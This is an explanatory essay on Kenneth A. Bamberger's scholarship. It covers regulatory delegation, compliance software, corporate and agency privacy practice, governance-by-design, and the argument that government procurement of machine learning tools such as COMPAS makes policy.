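# Kenneth A. Bamberger on Government Procurement and the Administrative Governance of Machine Learning

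## Bamberger and the delegation of public decisions to firms and software

Kenneth A. Bamberger is an American legal scholar who works on administrative law, corporate compliance and the regulation of technology. According to Berkeley Law's fall 2022 brochure, he holds the Rosalinde and Arthur Gilbert Foundation chair in law at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-directs the Berkeley Center for Law and Technology. He clerked for Justice David Souter of the US Supreme Court and practised at the firm Wilmer Hale before joining the faculty in 2005 (the date given in Justia's directory entry, *Kenneth A. Bamberger*).

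Bamberger studies how governments, private actors and technology together regulate behaviour, and how to safeguard the use of that power (ReligionLink, *Kenneth A. Bamberger*). His main co-author is Deirdre Mulligan, with whom he wrote *Privacy on the Ground*, a book on corporate privacy practice, and "Procurement as Policy" (2019), an article on government purchases of machine learning systems. Tel Aviv University's *Prof. Kenneth A. Bamberger* also lists platform governance and the use of cryptography to protect confidentiality as current subjects. Two articles he wrote alone, in 2006 and 2010, contain much of the theory behind this later work. They concern the discretion that regulators leave to private firms and the software firms use to exercise it.

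### The law of delegated decisions

The United States Congress often leaves much of the detail of its statutes to the agencies that carry them out. Bamberger (2006), in *Regulation as Delegation*, gives the usual reasons. Congress cannot itself execute the laws, and it lacks the resources to turn every principle into detailed policy, whereas an agency can employ experts, collect information and work on one problem for years. Lawyers once described the agency as a transmission belt that carried the legislature's commands to particular cases. That description became inaccurate when Congress began to write broad goals into statutes and expect agencies to choose among several lawful ways of reaching them.

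An agency with that much discretion may decide arbitrarily, or may favour a private interest or its own over the public's. If it does not have to explain itself, outsiders will struggle to tell when it does this. Bamberger derives from these dangers the standards he later applies to firms: rationality, responsiveness to public norms, and reviewability by others.

The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946 sets much of the procedure that agencies must follow. To make a rule, an agency must ordinarily publish a proposal, accept public comments, and take account of the resulting record when it adopts the final version, a process called notice and comment. Other statutes make agencies consider subjects they otherwise would not. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, for instance, requires them to prepare environmental impact statements.

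Courts then review the agency's decision. Under a test the Supreme Court set out in 1983, they set it aside as arbitrary and capricious if the agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, ignored an important aspect of the problem, gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence, or reached a result too implausible to attribute to expertise or a difference of view. Judges examine how the agency reasoned from the record, not whether they would have chosen the same policy.

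The APA's notice and comment requirement does not apply to matters relating to agency management or personnel, or to public property, loans, grants, benefits and contracts. The usual justification is that in these matters the government is running its own affairs as an owner, employer or customer, and could hardly hire staff or buy office supplies if each decision had to wait for public comment. The justification is weaker for the purchases that "Procurement as Policy" examines, which also determine how an agency will treat members of the public.

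### Regulation as Delegation

*Regulation as Delegation* starts from a change in how agencies regulate. A traditional rule prescribes a particular conduct or technology, and a firm either complies or does not. Such rules work poorly against risks that have many interacting causes and vary from firm to firm, because a rule can list only some of the causes and people then focus on those. Bamberger cites a rule that imposed extra administrative burdens on a neonatal clinic when a newborn died within 30 days. The rule encouraged staff to keep newborns alive until the thirtieth day, but long-term survival did not change. Measuring outcomes also fails when the harm is rare, as with a terrorist attack or a serious data breach. So regulators set a broad goal and leave firms to work out what it means and how to reach it.

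One of his examples is a rule that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of securities markets, adopted in 2003. Investment advisers often vote their clients' shares at company meetings, and an adviser may have reasons of its own to please the company's managers. The SEC required advisers to adopt procedures "reasonably designed" to ensure that they vote in the clients' best interest. It declined to prescribe any procedures, or even to publish a list of approved ones, because advisers differ too much for one approach to suit them all. Each adviser therefore has to decide what counts as a conflict of interest, who in the firm should handle a conflicted vote, and what "best interest" means when clients want different things. The Federal Trade Commission's data-security rule of the same year similarly required financial firms to build safeguards appropriate to their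 size, their activities and the sensitivity of their data.

Bamberger sees these as the same kind of decisions that Congress leaves to an agency when it writes an ambiguous statute. The firm is filling in the law, yet regulators still oversee it with monitoring and punishment, the tools they use to enforce specific commands. Those tools suit a firm that calculates whether breaking the law will pay, and clear rules suit a firm that wants to obey. Both approaches assume that the firm knows what the law requires and decides deliberately. Neither helps much when the law requires good judgment and the regulator can see little of how the firm reached its decision.

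The second of the article's three parts explains why firms may judge badly even when everyone in them means well. No individual can attend to everything, so organisations divide the work, give each unit a narrow goal and rely on routines. Information that is familiar and easy to summarise reaches managers, but early, tentative warnings about something outside the routine tend not to.

Bamberger's most detailed case is the sewage treatment plant on Nut Island in Boston Harbor, which he takes from an article by Paul Levy. A close, hard-working team kept the plant running and on budget, as management wanted. When the pumps wore out, the workers added more lubricant, and the oil ended up in the harbor. When grit threatened to choke the aeration tanks, they limited the inflow, which sent other untreated waste into the water. Nobody recorded an overflow, because that waste had never entered the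 plant. When they could not fully treat sewage, they added chlorine, which kills marine life, and piped the sewage out to sea. They corrected unusual acidity with alkali and so never had to find its cause. Each fix worked by the measure the team had been given, and senior managers saw an efficient plant and turned to other business.

The case supports the claim that good people in a well-run organisation can do lasting harm without noticing. It fits less well with the article's emphasis on profit-making firms, because the plant belonged to a state agency. Bamberger concedes that regulators can fall into the same routines, which matters for any remedy that relies on them.

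Individual psychology makes matters worse, because people favour information that confirms their beliefs and read ambiguous facts in their own interest. Bamberger relies on the legal scholar Donald Langevoort, who asked why companies mislead investors when the truth will come out anyway. Langevoort's answer is that managers who have publicly committed themselves to an optimistic story interpret each early warning in light of that story, and that the same thing happens at every level through which the warning passes. A study of more than 4,500 securities analysts found that those at firms with underwriting and trading businesses were less optimistic than those at pure brokerages, the opposite of what one would expect if conflicts of interest explained rosy forecasts. Optimism also rose with the time an analyst had covered a stock. This pattern is consistent with analysts gradually absorbing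 the company's outlook, though analysts who like a stock may also choose to cover it for longer.

Bamberger claims only that the problem is predictable in some cases, especially where a legal duty conflicts with the goals around which the firm is organised. His argument does not measure how often firms go wrong.

Bamberger's remedies pursue the aims of administrative law without its procedures. He rejects notice and comment and broad judicial review for firms because they would be slow and expensive and would expose business secrets, and because judges would have no standard for assessing a private decision. He proposes instead that regulators disrupt firms' routines from outside. A regulator can direct a named senior person to think about a specified decision at set intervals and to explain it to readers whose views that person cannot predict. Bamberger calls this "attention regulation".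 In one experiment he cites, subjects could either issue a fraudulent disclosure themselves or let an information system issue fraudulent reports at a given rate, and closer personal involvement cut fraud by 30 percent.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, gave Bamberger a partial test. Section 404 requires management to assess the company's internal controls every year, and an outside auditor to report on the assessment. In 2005, more than 1,250 of some 15,000 public companies disclosed material weaknesses. Of the companies that disclosed a qualified opinion on their controls after the deadline, 94 percent had certified the same controls as effective a quarter earlier. Bamberger notes that the substantive disclosure rules had not changed, and tentatively concludes that the new duties made people examine their controls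 more closely. Fear may explain part of the change, since publicity, prosecutions and auditors' scrutiny came at the same time as management's duty to assess controls, and the figures cannot separate their effects.

The other proposals bring in outsiders. Insurers see risks across many firms and can set conditions for cover. The Ethics Resource Center, a non-profit organisation, surveyed the staff of a large defence contractor that met its formal legal requirements. It found that 56 percent had observed what they feared was misconduct or another compliance problem, but comparatively few had reported it to their superiors. Regulators could learn what works in one firm and teach it to others, and both sides would keep revising their views. Bamberger's partial model for this is the US guidance on data breaches at financial institutions. A bank must tell its regulator when someone has probably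 gained unauthorised access to customer data, and must tell the customers when misuse is likely, so the regulator is already involved when the bank decides whether to notify customers.

Cost is the main objection. Bamberger cites Robert Clark's estimate that compliance with Sarbanes-Oxley cost American firms a total of $35 billion, and research suggesting that the act drove small firms out of the public markets. He also cites Roberta Romano, who called the act "quack corporate governance" and argued that markets had already adjusted to opaque accounts. His reply is limited, because he puts the balance of costs and benefits outside the article's scope. He argues that monitoring and punishment are also costly and imperfect, and that better design could make the internal controls on which firms already spend heavily more useful. This is a fair case for trying the remedies, but it does not show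 that they are worth the money, and the article ends by calling for empirical research on that point.

A regulator might also respond to the uncertainty by issuing detailed guidance, which firms generally want. Bamberger warns against relying on it because, once both sides have agreed on a list of acceptable steps, the firm completes the list and stops thinking, and the regulator loses the benefit of the expertise it enlisted the firm to provide.

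### Technologies of Compliance

Software can make such a list harder to change than any guidance document can. "Technologies of Compliance", Bamberger's 2010 article in the *Texas Law Review*, examines the automated systems that firms, particularly banks, use to manage risk and check their own conduct. The legal scholar Caroline Bradley reviewed the article in Jotwell in November 2009, shortly before it was published. She considers automation unavoidable in large financial companies because both the businesses and the rules are so complex. Like Bamberger, she is concerned about what happens to the law when it is translated into software.

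For example, an adviser that wants software to catch conflicts of interest under the SEC's voting rule must tell a programmer what a conflict is. The programmer needs data that the firm already holds and a condition that the computer can test, so the system might flag a vote whenever the company concerned pays the adviser more than a certain sum in fees. That test becomes the firm's working definition of a conflict, and it excludes a friendship between two executives because the database has no field for one. The firm has replaced the principle that the SEC deliberately chose with a specific rule that the SEC never saw.

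According to Bradley's review, Bamberger argues that programmers constantly make such choices and that these choices amount to interpreting the law. Managers may not fully understand the choices, because the systems emerge from exchanges between different kinds of experts who communicate imperfectly, and outsiders cannot examine them because the work is private and opaque. Legislators and regulators make law in public, whereas Bamberger describes these interpreters as "private third-parties invisible to regulators". Danielle Citron had made a similar argument about government in *Technological Due Process* (2008). She wrote that programmers inevitably alter established rules when they embed them in code, and that the public, elected officials and courts cannot review the changes. As at Nut Island, the problem therefore does not depend on a profit motive.

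The financial crisis of 2007–2008 made the argument urgent. Bamberger describes private automated systems that failed to recognise risks to banks' capital in the years before the crisis. Capital absorbs a bank's losses, and the international rules of the time allowed large banks to use their own models to calculate part of the capital they had to hold. For trading losses, the model estimated the amount that the bank should expect to exceed in only one ten-day period out of a hundred, using as little as one year of past prices. This reduced a duty to guard against danger to a single figure. After a calm year that figure fell, and so did the required capital. The figure also did not measure how large the loss might be in the hundredth period.

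The software was one cause among several. The formula was also partly to blame, and it would have produced the same figure on paper. Automation made the figure quick to produce and harder for a manager or an inspector to question. Regulators contributed too. Bradley points to the Turner Review, the British inquiry into the crisis, which noted that they had gone along with the market's over-reliance on complex models.

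Bamberger wants more transparency about how the systems work, more technical expertise among regulators, ongoing collaboration between regulators and firms in designing risk management, and a recognised role for human judgment alongside the software's output. He does not ask firms to give up the software.

The strongest counterevidence concerns the benefits of automation. Onnig Dombalagian, in *Compliance Personnel*, observes that algorithms can process vast amounts of information, pick up threats in real time and detect routine violations far more comprehensively than occasional enforcement. Fanto (2016), in *Dashboard Compliance*, considered a worry close to Bamberger's, that compliance officers who sit behind screens will check legal requirements more efficiently but neglect the informal work of encouraging good conduct. He found rising productivity and little sign so far of that harm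 in industry reports and enforcement actions, and suggested that software might even free officers for the informal work. Oxford Law Blogs' *RegTech* (2022) reports that firms that adopted compliance technology had fewer customer complaints and lower alleged damages, and that the technology also improved other parts of the business.

These findings count against any general suspicion of compliance software, but they bear less on Bamberger's narrower claim. Customers complain about harms they notice, and they will rarely notice that a bank's model has misapplied a capital rule. Dombalagian himself warns that people may come to treat the limits of a system as the limits of what compliance officers ought to do. He expects standards such as fair dealing to be weakened if firms approximate them with data points and fixed rules of thumb. He thinks smaller firms are especially at risk because they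 must take whatever systems they can afford.

Collaboration is the harder part of Bamberger's programme to defend, because his own earlier article described regulators and firms settling into a shared idea of compliance that neither went on to question. A regulator who helps to design a bank's risk software may come to adopt the assumptions about risk built into it. The regulator would reduce that danger by employing technical staff with the power to inspect systems they did not help to build. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took a step in this direction in autumn 2021, when it gave its examiners new procedures for reviewing companies' information technology, from compliance management to the algorithms that make credit decisions. By January 2023, according to Bloomberg Law's *Banks’ Reliance on Automated Compliance Systems Draws CFPB’s Eyes* (2023), the bureau had brought enforcement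 actions or published critical reports over failures in automated systems at several companies, including Wells Fargo.

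## How privacy and other values survive inside organisations and technical systems

Laws often give an organisation duties outside its main work, such as protecting privacy. These duties are called secondary mandates, and they may get in the way of the organisation's mission. A border agency that collects less information about travellers protects their privacy but may find it harder to identify them. Bamberger argued in *Regulation as Delegation* that organisations tend to neglect such duties because their routines serve other goals. He and Deirdre Mulligan then looked for organisations that had taken one seriously, studying corporate privacy officers first and then government agencies.

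### Privacy impact assessments in two departments

The Privacy Act of 1974 generally bars US agencies from disclosing personal records without consent, except for a "routine use". Agencies interpreted that exception broadly and left much of the work under the Act to mid-level staff who had other duties. In the E-Government Act of 2002, Congress required agencies to conduct a privacy impact assessment before developing or buying an information system that holds identifiable personal data. A senior information officer must review the assessment, and the agency must publish it where practicable. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which reviews agencies' spending and rules for the president, specified that the assessment must identify threats to privacy, discuss alternatives and ways to reduce the risks, justify the final design, and state what the agency decided as a result.

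In *Privacy Decisionmaking in Administrative Agencies* (2008), Bamberger and Mulligan used agencies' own reports to show that they complied unevenly with the requirement to conduct privacy impact assessments. In fiscal year 2006, 16 percent of the systems that needed an assessment lacked a complete or current one. Environmental impact statements, the rough model for these assessments, had also met resistance at first. Agencies took the statements seriously only after a White House council issued detailed guidelines and courts began to halt projects.

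Privacy assessments had no comparable support. President George W. Bush did not keep the Clinton administration's post of chief privacy counsellor at OMB, and by 2008 nobody had challenged an assessment in court. An official who obstructed a security programme to protect privacy also risked being blamed for a later attack.

Under these conditions, two departments planned to put radio-frequency identification (RFID) chips, which a reader can scan without contact, into travel documents. The State Department proposed an electronic passport in February 2005. Its chip would hold the details printed on the data page and a digital copy of the photograph, so a stranger with a reader might copy them without the owner's knowledge. Staff had discussed this danger by January 2003, but the department did not order tests until February 2005, several months after completing its assessment.

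That assessment was seven paragraphs long and filled a page and a half. It did not mention RFID, identify any risk from the chip or discuss alternatives. The proposed rule dismissed encryption because the chip held only what anyone could see on the data page, but strangers could read the chip through a pocket without being shown the passport. Amid criticism, the department added shielding to the cover, used a code to limit access to authorised readers, and encrypted transmission. The passport came out a year late, and the department never examined whether a wireless chip was the right choice.

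The Department of Homeland Security wanted to put chips in the form that foreign visitors carried, so that its US-VISIT programme could record when they left by land. Each chip would hold only a number, which officials could match to a record in a database. The department's two privacy assessments, of eight and thirty-three pages, described the flow of data and who could see it, and listed the threats with a response to each. The privacy officer also met privacy and immigration groups, whose concerns influenced later assessments and the design. Critics complained that the work had started too late, but the department had done more than it had to, because OMB let agencies decide whether to assess systems that held data about foreigners.

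Homeland Security abandoned the chips in February 2007. Tests had found them unreliable, and they could not show that the person leaving was the person who had entered. Bamberger and Mulligan believe that the assessments and the outside attention contributed greatly to this decision. The department said it abandoned the chips because the system did not serve its purpose, so the episode is better evidence of careful examination than of privacy prevailing over security.

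The authors attribute the contrast largely to people and their positions. The 2002 statute that created Homeland Security gave it the first privacy officer Congress had required in a federal department. Nuala O'Connor Kelly, the first to hold the post, had experience in the privacy profession and reported directly to the secretary. She kept the department and the White House from editing her office's assessments, hired lawyers and technologists, and placed privacy staff inside operating units, including US-VISIT.

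O'Connor Kelly also won the secretary's support for a committee of outside experts, to whom officials had to explain their plans. This resembles the "attention regulation" that Bamberger proposed for firms in 2006. At the State Department, the assistant secretary for administration was responsible for privacy along with many other matters, and the civil servants who did the daily privacy work had no comparable rank.

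Two cases are not enough to separate these causes, because Homeland Security had all of them and State had none. Homeland Security was also a new department, with few settled routines for a privacy officer to overcome. The dates weaken the explanation based on the committee. Both assessments appeared in 2004, but the department did not announce the committee's first members until February 2005. The committee can therefore have influenced only the later scrutiny of the chips.

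The good work on US-VISIT did not extend across the department either. In the 2006 figures, Homeland Security lacked a compliant assessment for 76 percent of its covered systems, the worst share the article lists. O'Connor Kelly had left by then, and after a ten-month vacancy the post went to a less assertive successor with weaker ties to the profession. Comparing the department's assessments before and after her departure would have better tested how much the officer mattered. Bamberger and Mulligan describe their analysis as preliminary.

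Robert Rosen, who reviewed a later version of the study for Jotwell in 2013, thought it applied to companies too. In his reading, a compliance expert needs the trust of the people who make daily decisions but must not adopt their outlook. Bamberger and Mulligan acknowledge that an officer who joins a team's work gives up some independence from it.

### Privacy officers in five countries

In 1994 the management scholar H. Jeff Smith examined seven US companies and found that executives left privacy to middle managers who knew little about it. Some firms had no policy in important areas, and others ignored the policies they had. Smith blamed the ambiguity of American law and recommended clearer principles and a government board, much as in Europe. Congress did not follow this advice. Yet Bamberger and Mulligan (2013) reported in *Privacy in Europe* that by 2012 many large companies had chief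 privacy officers, and the International Association of Privacy Professionals had more than 12,000 members.

In their 2015 book, *Privacy on the Ground*, Bamberger and Mulligan try to explain this change and compare it with events in Europe. They told the legal scholar Daniel Solove that they had conducted more than 100 interviews in the United States, Germany, France, Spain and the United Kingdom. They spoke mainly to privacy officers, but also to engineers, regulators and other practitioners. They chose the officers by asking academics, lawyers, advocates, regulators and journalists to name leaders in the field, so the sample was not random. Most of the people named worked for large companies.

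The American officers said that statutes set a minimum and left many of their questions unanswered. A customer who has accepted a privacy policy may still object when the company reuses the data for a new product, or when a connected device reveals their location. The officers therefore tried to work out what customers would expect, and treated a breach of those expectations as a business risk. They belonged to senior management and spent about half their time with regulators, advocates and other outsiders. They also relied on trained staff throughout the company. One company had twenty people who worked only on privacy and 300 more who dealt with it inside their business units.

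Leading German companies also gave their privacy officers high rank and a part in strategy. In France, where regulators had traditionally decided what privacy meant, the officers had lower rank and little influence on its meaning. Spanish officers concentrated on compliance and government relations and had limited contact with business units. British officers came from lower levels of management. Leading companies in France, Spain and Britain were moving towards German and American practices.

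Bamberger and Mulligan's explanation conflicts with Smith's. They argue that a company can hand exact legal steps to a compliance unit and forget about them, but a broad law requires someone who can judge what regulators and customers will demand next. That person gains influence because senior managers do not know what those demands will be.

Legal ambiguity cannot be the whole explanation, because American law was already ambiguous when Smith found companies neglecting privacy. The authors also credit active regulators, professional networks and outside pressure on companies. Germany and the United States arrived at similar practices from very different legal traditions, which gives this view some support, but five countries are too few to show how much each influence contributed.

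The book opens with Yahoo. In 2004 the company gave the Chinese government information about the identity of the dissident journalist Shi Tao, whom the government then imprisoned. Several years later Yahoo fought the US National Security Agency's demands for customer data in a secret court. Bamberger and Mulligan credit this change to the privacy staff and human rights programme that Yahoo had built in the meantime. But Yahoo had also faced public condemnation and a congressional hearing, and the later demands came from a different government, so the staff and programme may not fully explain the change.

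Privacy officers whom their peers admire have good reason to describe their programmes favourably, so interviews with them may reflect their intentions more than their practice. Bamberger and Mulligan reply that they studied the leaders because other companies copy them, and did not mean their results to describe companies in general. They also examined organisation charts and internal documents and talked to the managers and engineers who carried out the policies. These checks make it likely that the structures existed, but the study compared management practices, not results for customers, so it does not establish that customers suffered fewer breaches or unwanted uses of their data.

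Later work gives more reason for caution. *Towards Creating Infrastructures for Values and Ethics Work* (2025) points to research in which technology workers met barriers of power when they raised possible harms. Workers often lack the authority to decide what to do about those harms, and those with that authority often have financial reasons not to address them. In *Recentering Public Values in AI Governance* (2025), Mulligan and Bamberger repeat their 2021 warning that governance in private hands can produce "symbolic or ceremonial structures" that make a company look legitimate but do little for the public.

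European law has also changed since the interviews conducted there between 2010 and 2012. At that time an EU directive left each member state to write its own privacy statute. The General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018, applies directly in every member state and allows fines of up to 4 percent of a company's worldwide revenue. It also requires many organisations to appoint a data protection officer who reports to the highest level of management and takes no instructions about how to do the job.

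The law therefore gives European officers some of the standing that O'Connor Kelly had to secure for herself. A company can still treat the appointment as just another formality, a habit Bamberger and Mulligan found in France and Spain. Their comparison of countries covers the period before the regulation, so it cannot show which effect has been stronger.

### Values built into technology

A privacy officer can ask colleagues to reconsider a decision at the next meeting, but that is harder once engineers have built the decision into a phone or a network. Mulligan and Bamberger examined this problem in *Saving Governance-By-Design* (2018). Governance-by-design is their term for deliberately using technical design to enforce a rule or promote a value. For example, a driver can break an ordinary speed limit in an emergency and explain the reason to a judge, but not if a device caps the car's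 speed. People may also come to see the cap as simply how cars work rather than as a policy somebody chose.

Congress tried this method in the mid-1990s, when it required telephone networks to give the police access to certain user information. The statute left carriers free to use encryption and to let their customers use it. It did not answer most of the harder questions about encryption, according to *(Apple + CALEA)*, a law journal article on the statute and its bearing on Apple.

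Those questions returned in 2016, when the FBI wanted to read an iPhone used by one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. Fortune (2016) reported that the FBI asked Apple to write new software to undermine the phone's security features and obtained a court order, which Apple resisted. The FBI's director denied seeking a precedent for future cases. But Just Security pointed to a leaked National Security Council memo about a wider government effort to find ways around encryption.

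Mulligan and Bamberger called the case one battle in the "design wars", and it illustrates the faults they found in governance-by-design in their 2018 article. Software written to open one phone might weaken the security of many others. The court had to consider the needs of one investigation and the objections of one company, although the outcome could affect everyone who relied on the same protection. Judges seldom have the technical knowledge to assess such risks, and the public had no part in the proceedings. The general question remained open when the FBI bought a hacking tool from a third party and backed down, as the Scholars Strategy Network's *How to Think about Access by Law Enforcement to Encrypted Electronic Data* recounts.

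The article proposes four rules. Designers should act with modesty and restraint to keep systems flexible. Human and public rights should have priority. Regulators should have enough authority to weigh several values against each other, and enough technical expertise to understand the consequences. Policymaking should remain public even when it takes the form of engineering. The rule on rights does not by itself settle a case like Apple's, in which privacy and public safety were both at stake. Mulligan and Bamberger leave such conflicts to democratic deliberation, which depends heavily on the public recognising that a conflict exists.

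They call the condition that makes this possible "political visibility," which means that the public and officials can see that a technical choice is a policy choice, and how it was settled. Publishing the code is not enough. Suppose a state uses software to find people on its voter roll who have died or moved away. Looser matching will remove more outdated entries but also more eligible voters. A programmer could find the matching setting in the code without learning whether anyone had weighed missing outdated entries against removing eligible voters.

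The US Census Bureau made a choice of this kind easier to see when it adopted differential privacy, which adds random noise to statistics to make it hard to learn anything about an individual. More noise protects people better but makes the figures less accurate. The bureau released demonstration data from different versions of the system, and Mulligan and Bamberger cite research that found this helped people explore what each version would mean for them.

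Engineers can fix a value in a system's design, an organisation can set it when it installs the system, or users can choose for themselves. In their rule on flexibility, Mulligan and Bamberger advise policymakers to protect values at the "least intrusive point" and to provide "technological hooks" that allow different choices in different settings. A school and a newsroom, for example, may want different limits on what their staff can read online, so a filter that each can adjust serves them better than one built into the network. Design decisions also last a long time, so whoever makes them decides for later users with other needs.

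Security is harder to add later. The State Department could add encryption to its passport before issuing it, with a year's delay, but could not easily have added it to millions of passports already in use. A hook can also create a security weakness. The software that the FBI wanted would have let the authorities unlock a few phones while keeping most locked, but other people might have learned to use it too.

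The advice therefore suits values on which people can differ without putting one another at risk. Designers need to fix basic protections such as encryption early, but they can let an organisation decide later which staff may read the data and how long to keep it. Mulligan and Bamberger ask for flexibility only "wherever possible", which allows for fixing basic protections early.

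## When buying a machine learning system makes policy

When a Wisconsin court sentenced Eric Loomis, it considered a risk score from COMPAS, a program the state had bought from Northpointe. COMPAS uses statistics about earlier offenders to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Loomis objected, among other things, to its use of gender. Wisconsin's Supreme Court does not let judges treat gender as a factor in sentencing, but in 2016 it allowed them to consider the scores as long as they received warnings about the program. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

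The Solicitor General, who represents the federal government before the Supreme Court, had advised against hearing it. He conceded that the use of gender in such scores raised "a serious constitutional question", but considered the case unsuitable because it was unclear how COMPAS accounted for gender. No court that heard the case could establish what the program did. Wisconsin said that it gave men and women the same assessment and then compared each person with a group of their own gender. Such a comparison can change the result. If women tend to have lower raw scores than men, a woman whose score is average among all offenders will look risky compared with other women.

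Mulligan and Bamberger (2019), in *Procurement as Policy*, found no sign that Wisconsin had discussed the question before buying COMPAS. The state seemed to have left the decision to Northpointe.

Their general argument is that designing a machine learning system involves some policy decisions. Such a system finds patterns in past data and applies them to new cases, and its designers must decide what it should predict, which data it should use and which mistakes matter most. An agency that buys a finished product leaves these decisions to the vendor. Nobody in government then gives reasons for the policy or compiles a record of the evidence, and administrative law treats policy made without either as arbitrary. Agencies should therefore adopt such systems through a process suited to making policy.

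The claim about vendors rests largely on a study by Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman, who requested records about six algorithmic programs from 42 agencies in 23 states. Only Allegheny County supplied both its algorithm and substantial detail about how developers had built it. Most of the agencies had no record of what problem the program was supposed to solve or how they would measure success. Some cities withheld documents as trade secrets, so a reply with few documents does not always mean officials knew little.

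Purchasing law does not fill the gap. Its rules promote good prices, competition and fairness to bidders, and generally only a losing bidder can challenge a contract. The APA also exempts contracts from notice and comment. In 1969 the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises on agency procedure, recommended ending that exemption. The Department of Agriculture waived the exemption in 1971 and reclaimed it only in 2013.

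### Five choices in the design of a system

Designers have to decide what a system should optimise, and their decision rests on assumptions about how people behave. The Department of Agriculture used software to search food stamp transactions for signs of fraud, on the assumption that fraud looks much the same in every community. In 2002 the department disqualified several Somali grocers from the programme after the software flagged large purchases made minutes apart, totals in whole dollars, and households that made several unusually large purchases in a month.

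Florangela Davila, a reporter for the *Seattle Times*, found innocent explanations. East African women often shopped in groups of two or three. Families without cars made fewer, larger trips, and might spend $150 on a whole goat to freeze. Customers also ordered meat by the dollar, not by the pound. These explanations show that someone should have considered whether one model could fairly cover all shoppers, though they don't prove that every shop was honest. The department had already given up its exemption for contracts and benefits, but doing so evidently does little good unless officials recognise that a software design can work as a rule.

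The target variable is what a system predicts. Nobody can observe every crime that people commit after release, so designers of recidivism tools use re-arrest instead. Police have historically patrolled communities of colour more heavily, and research that Mulligan and Bamberger cite found that officers are more likely to arrest black people than white people for the same behaviour. A tool can therefore predict arrests accurately and still exaggerate racial differences in offending. Jennifer Skeem and Jennifer Eno Louden, who evaluated COMPAS for California's prison department in 2007, found little evidence that it measured what its makers said it did.

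A model also contains a theory of how events come about. PredPol, a program that dozens of American police departments bought to predict where crimes would occur, used a model from the study of earthquakes. It divided crimes into background events and "aftershocks" set off by earlier crimes. Aftershocks spread outwards from their source and become rarer with time and distance. Crimes may not follow this pattern, and some kinds of crime may lead to others more often than other kinds do. The police also never learn of many crimes, so the data show only part of the supposed pattern. These are good reasons to test the analogy before buying the program, but they do not show that its predictions were bad. Mulligan and Bamberger report no test of how accurate the predictions were.

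COMPAS also illustrates the choice of training data, the examples from which a system derives its patterns. Its formulas came from a sample of people on probation in New York, and Skeem and Eno Louden could not tell whether the formulas would work for prisoners or parolees in California. Offenders supplied much of the data themselves, with no protection against exaggeration or concealment. A 2012 report had recommended that Wisconsin check the program against its own population, but the state had not done so when the court sentenced Loomis. The state's Supreme Court required a warning about this omission, among others, but Mulligan and Bamberger doubt that a judge without statistical training could make much use of it.

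Last, someone must decide how officials will use the output. Amazon's Rekognition compares a photograph with a database of faces and reports a match when its confidence score passes a threshold. The default threshold was 80 percent, although Amazon recommended 99 percent for many police uses in its documentation. When researchers at the American Civil Liberties Union used the default, the software wrongly matched 28 members of Congress, about 5 percent of the legislature, with people in a database of arrest photographs. A disproportionate number of the 28 were African-American or Latino. The researchers did not test the software at 99 percent. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more true ones, and a police department cannot determine from data how many missed suspects it should accept to avoid one wrongful stop.

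### Why a measure of fairness is a choice

Mulligan and Bamberger include the measure of fairness among these policy choices, and arithmetic supports them because different measures can conflict. An agency might want a "high risk" label to be right equally often for two groups. It might also want people who will not reoffend to have the same chance of being wrongly labeled in either group. When the groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect tool generally cannot do both unless it misses a larger share of reoffenders in one group than in the other.

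The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova set out the relationship in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017):

False positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, the share of the group that reoffends. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of "high risk" labels that are right. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders the tool misses. The false positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders it labels high risk.

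In an invented example, the tool has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.35 in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In the group with a base rate of 0.3, 300 people reoffend and the tool correctly labels 195 of them as reoffenders. Because only 60 percent of its labels are right, it also wrongly labels 130 others, about 19 percent of the 700 people who don't reoffend. In the group with a base rate of 0.5, it correctly labels 325 of the 500 reoffenders and wrongly labels about 217 of the 500 others, or 43 percent.

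An agency could lower the second group's false positive rate to 19 percent, but only by giving up something else. If it keeps the PPV at 0.6, the tool will miss 72 percent of that group's reoffenders instead of 35 percent. If it keeps the FNR at 0.35, the PPV must rise to about 0.78, which requires a more accurate tool for that group and makes the same label mean different things in the two groups.

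ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed over COMPAS in this way in 2016. ProPublica objected that the program wrongly labelled black defendants high risk far more often than white defendants. Northpointe replied that its scores were about equally reliable for both groups. An engineer can calculate both measures, but the results don't determine which one a court system should prefer.

### The legal test

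Agencies also buy much software that makes no policy towards the public, such as programs that protect their networks or manage supplies. Mulligan and Bamberger use older court decisions to distinguish these purchases from those that do make policy. They ask whether a design limits the agency's future discretion and whether it reflects a value judgment about how to carry out the law.

The limit on discretion comes from cases such as *Pickus v. United States Board of Parole* (1974). The board had issued a table that set the range of months a prisoner would serve, based on six classes of offence and four classes of a "salient factor score". The board called the table a general statement of policy, which needs no public comment. The federal appeals court in Washington disagreed, because calculating the score was mechanical and had serious consequences for prisoners. The court reached the same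 conclusion about an earlier list of factors that contained no formula, because even a list would narrow what the board's members considered.

In *Community Nutrition Institute v. Young* (1987), the same court considered the levels of contaminants in food at which the Food and Drug Administration would take action. The agency called these levels non-binding, but the court found that such precise figures bound the agency in practice. A recidivism tool's cutoff between medium and high risk can constrain a judge in a similar way.

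The test for value judgments comes from *Hoctor v. US Department of Agriculture* (1996). A regulation required "appropriate" fences around dangerous animals, and an internal memorandum set their height at eight feet. Judge Richard Posner reasoned that nobody could derive that number from the word "appropriate", so the department had made a rule by choosing one of several possible methods. Similarly, nobody can derive an 80 percent threshold for matching faces from a statute about policing.

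These decisions concerned notice and comment, but Mulligan and Bamberger use them more broadly to show when an agency is making policy and must give reasons for it. They accept that an agency could give those reasons through other procedures. The exemption for contracts is therefore less of an obstacle, because it removes the duty to invite comments but leaves arbitrary and capricious review in place.

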